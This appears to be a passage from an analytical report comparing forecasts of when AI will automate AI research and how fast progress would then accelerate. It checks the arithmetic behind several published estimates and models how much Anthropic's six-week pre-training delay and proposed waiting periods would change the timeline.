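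Tadepalli uses only the rate of change, so a wrong starting level doesn't by itself undermine the estimate. The slow observed rate is a more serious problem. Part of the gap between the predicted and observed rates surely arises because companies take time to hand over work their models could already do. Another part comes from Anthropic's choice to weight tasks by current staff hours, which makes automated tasks count for less. A company might also automate little at first and then a great deal at once, when its agents become reliable enough to work unsupervised. Still, the conversion has predicted a rate several times higher than the rate in the only company data available.

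Much of this should become clear over the next year. If people's share keeps falling as it did from February to August, Claude will lead about 59% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2027. If Tadepalli's conversion holds from now on, Claude will lead about 94% that month.

### Where the conversion is weakest

Tadepalli uses 96 timed METR tasks, but only the 15 longest affect the estimate of $k$, and only five of those took people eight hours or more.

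In a true Pareto tail, $k$ would be the same wherever the tail began. In this sample it rises from 0.52 for tasks longer than one hour to 0.73 above two hours and 1.31 above four. Tadepalli checks the baseline against two other datasets. The tasks in METR's first trial with software developers give 1.87, but METR had asked for tasks of at most two hours, so long tasks would be rare in that data anyway. A set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations gives 1.34, but that estimate uses a different method, and the tasks come mostly from jobs far from AI research.

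A second weakness is that the conversion measures difficulty only by task length. Choosing next year's research direction may take a few meetings, so the conversion would count it as automated long before a month of data cleaning. METR also scores its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness that real work often has, such as unclear goals. The average task has about three, and none has more than eight. If messy work is hard to automate whatever its length, longer horizons on tidy tasks won't reduce the amount of messy work left for people at the assumed rate.

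The conversion also counts a task as automated when a model succeeds half the time. Tadepalli rightly answers that horizons at 80% reliability have doubled just as fast as those at 50%, so the cutoff doesn't affect the rate. But a stricter cutoff makes every date later. If a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, its horizon at 80% reliability is about a third as long as at 50%, and at 99% it is about a seventieth. If horizons double every 131 days, models would reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length seven months after reaching 50%, and 99% more than two years after. A company doesn't need 99% where it can easily check the result, but it may where a mistake would ruin a three-month training run.

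### Dated forecasts

Most published dates for the automation of AI research fall in 2027 or 2028, but they refer to different achievements. The earliest comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's view as of November. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated the odds of AI that can build its own successor. In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, about the pace of progress.

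| Source | What would happen | By when | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 | "Likely", with no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | The company has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal |
| Chan and colleagues | AI automates AI R&D projects that take months | Mid-2028 | A tentative extrapolation |
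| Jack Clark | An AI system can build its successor | End of 2028 | 60% |
| Experts in METR's pilot | The growth rate of AI progress triples | 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot | The growth rate of AI progress triples | 2029 | 8% |

OpenAI's date is a target with no stated probability. The company did meet its earlier goal of building an automated research intern on time, by its own definition of an intern.

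Chan and colleagues offer their forecast only as a tentative extrapolation: "months-long AI R&D projects will be automated by mid-2028". Their basis is METR's time horizons, which they describe as doubling about every three months since 2024. The arithmetic is easy to repeat. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026, about 26 months before mid-2028:

| Doubling time | Horizon in mid-2028, in working time |
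|---|---|
| 3 months | More than 3 years |
| 131 days (METR's trend since 2023) | About 6 months |
| 196 days (METR's trend for 2019–2025) | About 6 weeks |

The forecast doesn't depend on the fastest trend, and even the slow one comes fairly close to meeting it. Its weak point is the word "automated", because the extrapolation is for 50% success on tasks like METR's, so someone would still have to identify which half of the months-long projects had failed.

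A forecaster could hold both Clark's 60% and the higher of the pilot's two figures (20% and 8%), because AI might be able to build its successor without the pace of progress tripling. That could happen if building the successor were very expensive, if chips for experiments ran short, or if each improvement were harder than the last. The pilot also predates the automation figures that companies published in 2026, so its participants might well answer differently now.

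### A forecast that moved by more than a year

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts often enough to show what they depend on. The first milestone in its model is an "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Full automation of research comes later, with the "Superhuman AI Researcher", the milestone in the table.

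In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change was based partly on METR's faster trend and partly on Kokotajlo's own judgement. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

That threshold is close to a guess. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift. They subtract one from the uplift, estimate how long the result takes to double, and continue the trend until uplift reaches the level an Automated Coder would provide. For example, if uplift is 1.5 today, it would rise to 2, 3, 5 and 9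 with successive doublings. This avoids arguing about task lengths, but it makes the forecast depend on uplift, which METR has found very hard to measure in its trials and surveys.

In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all of the forecasters expected it to arrive in 2027. The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is

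$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$$

and a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI progress substantially, but it conflicts with Google DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration. Both could be true if Anthropic automated sooner, or if the effect had not yet reached the released models that Google DeepMind's index covers. However, METR wouldn't be surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. By the same calculation, AI's contribution could be between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold, and a 1.2-fold contribution would remove much of the reason for the revision. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly because of Anthropic's redactions.

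The group's record gives some reason for caution about 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures of AI had advanced at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The predictions were still good for ones so specific, and much closer than forecasts that little would happen.

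### How fast would progress be after full automation?

Chan and colleagues calculate how long the pace of software progress would take to rise tenfold if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. They use the growth equation from the fully automated model, in which the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$:

1. Averages over three subfields of AI research give $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. The exponent $\lambda-\beta$ is then 0.39, and $r$ is about 1.4.
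2. Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double $\log_2(10)/0.39 \approx 8.5$ times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
4. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, from a recent estimate of how fast training efficiency is improving.

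The nine doublings together take

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes near the end. In the first 12 months, efficiency doubles 3.7 times, compared with 2.7 times at a constant pace, so the change might not feel like an explosion to people at the company. The ninth doubling takes only two weeks. If the doublings continued forever, their lengths would add up to about 19 months, so the equation predicts infinite efficiency within two months of the tenfold pace. Something would have to slow progress before then, and it could easily do so before the pace had risen tenfold. Companies' training runs now take three months or more, much longer than a two-week doubling.

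The same method gives very different answers with other plausible inputs. If $D$ is the length of the first doubling, the time until the pace is ten times as fast is

$$T = \frac{0.9\,D}{1-2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}}$$

| Assumptions | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' values | 17 months |
| Efficiency now grows threefold a year, so the first doubling takes 7.6 months | 29 months |
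| $\lambda$ is 1, with the same $r$ | 23 months |
| $\lambda$ is 0.5, with the same $r$ | 44 months |
| $\lambda$ is 1 and $r$ is 1.89, as for language models | 15 months |
| $\lambda$ is 1 and $r$ is 1.07, as in Tadepalli's baseline | 7.6 years |
| $r$ is 1 or less | Never |

The value of $r$ matters most, especially near one, where the published estimates are consistent with either an acceleration of a few years or none at all. Duplicated effort matters more than it might seem, and a $\lambda$ of 1.4 is hard to believe for millions of copies of one model. Chan and colleagues leave compute and data bottlenecks out of this calculation.

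One omission, however, could make this estimate too slow. The estimate starts from the current pace, at which a doubling takes 4.5 months, but full automation could add a huge AI workforce almost at once. If this made research five times as fast from the first day, every doubling would take a fifth as long. The 17 months would shrink to between three and four months, and the pace would then be 50 times today's.

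Davidson and Houlden include such a jump in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They give a distribution of possible paths based on three uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up from full automation, $r$, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate a probability of about 60% that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means total AI progress at recent rates, including the part that came from more computing power.

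Those odds assume that full automation has already happened, so they aren't directly comparable with the dated forecasts. Someone who accepts Clark's 60% for the end of 2028, and treats an AI that can build its successor as full automation, would put about 36% on AI reaching that point by then and going on to compress more than three years of progress into one. Davidson and Houlden's 60% also depends on their judgement about $r$, which nobody has measured well. Their range for it runs from 0.4 to 3.6.

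Large changes could happen even without acceleration. If efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, a fully automated workforce on a fixed stock of chips would grow 100-fold in two and a half years. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### What a six-week delay would change

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed a "waiting period" of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

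The AI Futures Project put these measures into its model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the median effects:

| Measure | Delay in the model |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI R&D, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
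| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI R&D, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The first figure is so small because the delay holds up only one training run. During those six weeks, researchers and agents keep using the models they already have to find better methods. The delayed run uses those methods, so it produces a better model than it would have in November, and the company ends up close to where it would have been without the delay.

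It loses the new model's help during the weeks when that model would otherwise have existed. Suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster. Working without it for 42 days would then mean losing about two and a half days of progress. This is a simplified illustration, and the group's model has many more parts. The loss would be larger if each new model sped up research more, as one would expect later in an acceleration.

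A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with research late, so the next arrives later still, and the delays add up. But the total delay is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one the company is holding back. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's latest takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

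Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. How far off it could be depends on how heavily further progress relies on new pre-training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine a proposal to cap how well pre-trained models may predict text. They find it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher. If so, delaying pre-training would barely slow progress. If post-training gains are instead running out and each generation of models has to wait for the previous one, a six-week delay to pre-training could set progress back by most of six weeks.

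Under the cap, companies would keep finding better training methods without using them, then catch up quickly once someone lifted or broke the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pre-training methods.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length could matter in the race between companies even if it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic wanted the delay so that it had time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment before training began, and the modelled days don't measure that benefit either.
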